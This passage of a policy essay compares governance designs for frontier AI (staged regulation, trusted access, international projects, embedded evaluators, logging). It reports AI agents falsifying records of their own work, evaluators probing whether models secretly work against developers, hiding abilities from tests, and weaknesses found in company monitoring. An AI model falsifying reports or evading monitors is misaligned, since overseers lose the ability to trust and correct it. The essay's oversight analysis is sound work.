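*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how regulation could tighten in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs and might later need approval for them. Auditors could send cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre. If a chip didn't respond in time, it might be in use for a secret training run, but the test wouldn't reveal what it was computing. Regulators could also keep a model off the market until independent testers had examined it. A company that broke the rules would lose access to advanced chips, so the government could end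 its frontier work without seizing the company.

This arrangement would make abuse by officials harder, because they would need a company's cooperation. It would also give the public the benefits of the models. But it would probably allow more misuse by outsiders. It would also preserve competition between domestic companies, and Bostrom accepts that if one company declines to make a harmful product, another may make it instead.

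The most serious objection, in my view, is that requiring every researcher to hold a government clearance lets officials decide who works at the company. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked Robert Oppenheimer's clearance after he had argued against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. A company that depends on clearances may find it hard to refuse a government request, and the ability to refuse is the main advantage of keeping it private.

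### Staged release through trusted access

Trusted access can apply to a company's model or a state's. The developer keeps the weights and gives access to one group at a time. Government testers might come first, followed by the people who maintain important software, then hospitals and water companies, and finally the public, with stronger safeguards. The developer can close an account at any stage, and outside testers can examine the model before each new group gets access.

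Project Glasswing showed that defenders with early access can find and repair many flaws. A closed project might keep those flaws secret. But giving defenders access also increases the risk of unauthorised use, as when a private Discord group got into Mythos Preview on its first day.

The harm that trusted access lets through may be small compared with its benefit. At the starting values in the earlier estimate of harm averted, four months of complete withholding prevents about 22 units of harm. Trusted access would prevent about 20 if it let through a tenth of the misuse that withholding would have stopped. Defenders could make up the difference with repairs that cut later misuse by 2% for a year, from 10 units a month to 9.8. To do that, they would still have to make repairs faster than most open-source projects did in 2026.

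The main weakness is that someone has to choose the users. Officials who approve customers case by case, as they did for GPT-5.6, could favour a friendly bank or exclude a newspaper that had criticised them. Published rules and a right of appeal would help, but a small clinic with no security staff would probably still get access later than Microsoft.

### One project to train, several companies to sell

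A single project could do the first, most expensive stage of training and test the result for catastrophic risks, while the law barred it from selling anything. More than five separate companies would adapt the model, build products and sell access. The project could keep the weights on its own machines and let the companies work there. A regulator would inspect the project, and the legislature could end the arrangement by cutting off the project's funding or licence.

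Compared with a closed project, this arrangement would give the public more of the benefits and make it harder for the project to turn its lead into commercial or political power. It would also avoid a domestic race to train bigger models. But more people could misuse the products, and thieves could try to get in through each company's connection to the project.

The ban on selling has a partial precedent. A 1956 court settlement largely confined AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, to regulated communications until the company was broken up in 1984, and required it to license its patents to other firms. A court could enforce those limits because AT&T was a private company. If the government owned the training project, the ban would depend on the government's willingness to obey it.

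The project would also need to use its own models, because testing them properly means adapting them into agents, including agents that do AI research. Accidents like the Hugging Face attack could therefore still happen. The project's leaders would have exclusive access to the newest model until the companies received it.

### An allied public-private partnership

In a US-led partnership, allied governments and companies would train frontier models together at heavily secured facilities. The weights would presumably stay there, and the partners would have to agree on who could use the models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* also proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to check that each country enforces its own rules.

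The partnership would begin with a pilot project and invest more if the pilot went well. It would then absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. The allies could therefore end it easily in the first few years, but leaving would be much harder once their own projects had closed.

A partnership would give allies a say and a share of the benefits, and it would make it harder for officials in one country to abuse the model in secret. The risk of theft might increase, because every country would bring its own staff. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs reached Los Alamos with the British team. The effect on China is unclear. A partnership might look less like an American bid for dominance, or it might look like an alliance forming against China, especially since adversaries would be invited to negotiate last.

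Time is the biggest problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* accepts that building its institutions may take years or decades, whereas rivals catch up with frontier models in months. The plan also relies on chips to persuade countries to join, and would lose much of that influence if developers learned to train frontier models with far fewer chips or across many small sites.

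### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes building AGI through a body similar to Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States about 61% of the votes, and permanent agreements replaced them in 1973.

The nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to train its models and could sell access to those models. Members would need the project's approval to train any model outside it using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations.

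The project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, for example by dividing the decryption key so that a set number of pieces is needed to recover it. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could disable the data centres. The arrangement would expire five years after the project built AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner, and members would have to agree on a permanent replacement by then.

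The US would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make everyday decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds. The other founders would share 15%, countries in good standing would get 10%, and new members could buy the remaining 23%. If every share voted, the US could pass a major decision only with nearly all the other founders' votes or some votes from outside the founding group.

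But the allies' protection is weaker than it looks. If unsold shares didn't vote, the US would start with 52 of 77 votes, or about 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The same would happen if companies bought all the remaining shares, because company shares carry no votes. Forethought's summary would protect the allies in both cases by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but its draft treaty leaves that condition out.

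This design should make abuse by one government harder, and the ban on outside training would give the project more time to pause when a model looked dangerous. Its drawbacks are that decisions would be slow and selling access would allow some misuse. The strongest objection is that the United States might ignore the rules when they mattered most. Splitting the weights protects stored copies, but a model has to be assembled in a data centre before anyone can use it, and half the data centres would be in the United States. The foreign-held switches are meant to prevent a takeover, but Forethought doubts the US would accept them.

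Forethought tentatively favours the plan over the alternatives it considers feasible. The author has become more hesitant since writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as part of a line of research that Forethought does not plan to continue.

### How the designs compare

The table gives the likely effect of each design relative to a closed national project. Entries marked E have at least some direct evidence, often only one or two cases, and entries marked A rest on argument.

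| Design | Misuse by outsiders | Theft or leak | Accidents and loss of control | Abuse by the holder | Conflict between states | Lost benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private developers with state-grade security | Worse (E) | Similar (A) | Unclear (A) | Better (A) | Slightly better (A) | Better (E) |
| Trusted access | Slightly worse (E) | Slightly worse (A) | Unclear (A) | Slightly better (A) | Little change (A) | Better (E) |
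| Training project that cannot sell | Worse (A) | Slightly worse (A) | Unclear (A) | Better (A) | Little change (A) | Better (A) |
| Allied partnership | Similar (A) | Possibly worse (E) | Slightly better (A) | Better (A) | Unclear (A) | Better for allies (A) |
| Intelsat model | Slightly worse (A) | Unclear (A) | Slightly better (A) | Better (A) | Unclear (A) | Better (A) |

All five would probably reduce abuse by the holder, but none of those entries is based on direct evidence. Trusted access has the best evidence for preserving benefits while increasing misuse only modestly. It could also be combined with any of the other four.

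### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for months and can follow a model through training and internal use, so this safeguard is especially useful for a model that may never be released. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among evaluators' needs. The company also wants evaluators to have deep access and freedom to publish. It compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

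Bank examiners are a useful comparison, but unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its own evaluators. Even bank examiners can fail. The Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed outside evaluators. By December Anthropic had largely done so with one organisation, while OpenAI had started a narrower arrangement.

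Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so the final terms gave METR more independence than that report suggested.

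METR has already shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, a survey about how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent or have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

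OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.
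- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own safety tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors' access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

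Apollo's publication terms are better than its access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has too much control over what the assessors investigate. Zvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Both criticisms are fair, though the assessors may still find problems that OpenAI missed.

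The other companies that signed the White House accord had until the end of December to appoint an outside auditor, a weaker commitment than embedding an evaluator with access similar to an employee's.

In a state project, evaluators who reported to its director would add little. Congress could appoint some of them instead, and an allied government could send others. They would need legal permission to tell Congress about a danger even if the president objected. The science of testing would still limit what they could learn. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from these tests about how a model behaves in other settings.

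### Published criteria and time limits

A government could publish the conditions under which it would withhold a model, then explain which ones the model met. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a possible starting point. It covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (close to marginal risk), and either immediate or impossible to undo.

The framework also separates "High" capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could create unprecedented ones. Models with High capability need adequate safeguards before release, and models with Critical capability also need them during development. A state project should apply the same principle to internal use. Some details of the tests would have to stay secret so that nobody could use them to train a model to hide its abilities.

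Withholding could also expire automatically, perhaps after four months, unless a body outside the project renewed it. The project would have to show that outsiders still couldn't get an equally capable model and that the delay was preventing harm or giving defenders time to make repairs.

Time limits work badly when the person who benefits from a power can renew it. Presidents have renewed the US national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A vote in Congress is a stronger check, but only if members and the public know how the power is being used. In 2011 Congress extended Section 215 of the Patriot Act when few people knew that the NSA was using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection when the law next came up for renewal in 2015.

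### Shared access and logged use

A government could keep a model from the public without giving the executive branch sole use of it. Congress's auditors could use the model to search the project's records, and courts could use it to check technical claims in applications for surveillance warrants. Defenders could use it to look for flaws in their own software. To limit the risk of theft, all of them could work at the project's site instead of connecting from their own offices.

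Congressional oversight would help least if one party controlled both Congress and the presidency and had little interest in investigating itself. Giving the minority party on the oversight committees its own access would partly solve that problem.

A separate agency should keep a log of who used the model, on whose authority, for what purpose, and what the model did. The NSA's experience with surveillance shows why someone also has to read the log. In 2013 its inspector general told Congress of 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance. One man looked up a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and an audit found the searches four days later. Another had listened to women's phone calls for about five years before one of the women became suspicious.

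AI agents can also falsify records of their own work, as some of OpenAI's did in July, so the logging system has to be beyond their reach. METR recommends treating such tools as critical to security. Its staff spent three weeks stress-testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, then three weeks testing OpenAI's with a Redwood researcher, and found new weaknesses both times.
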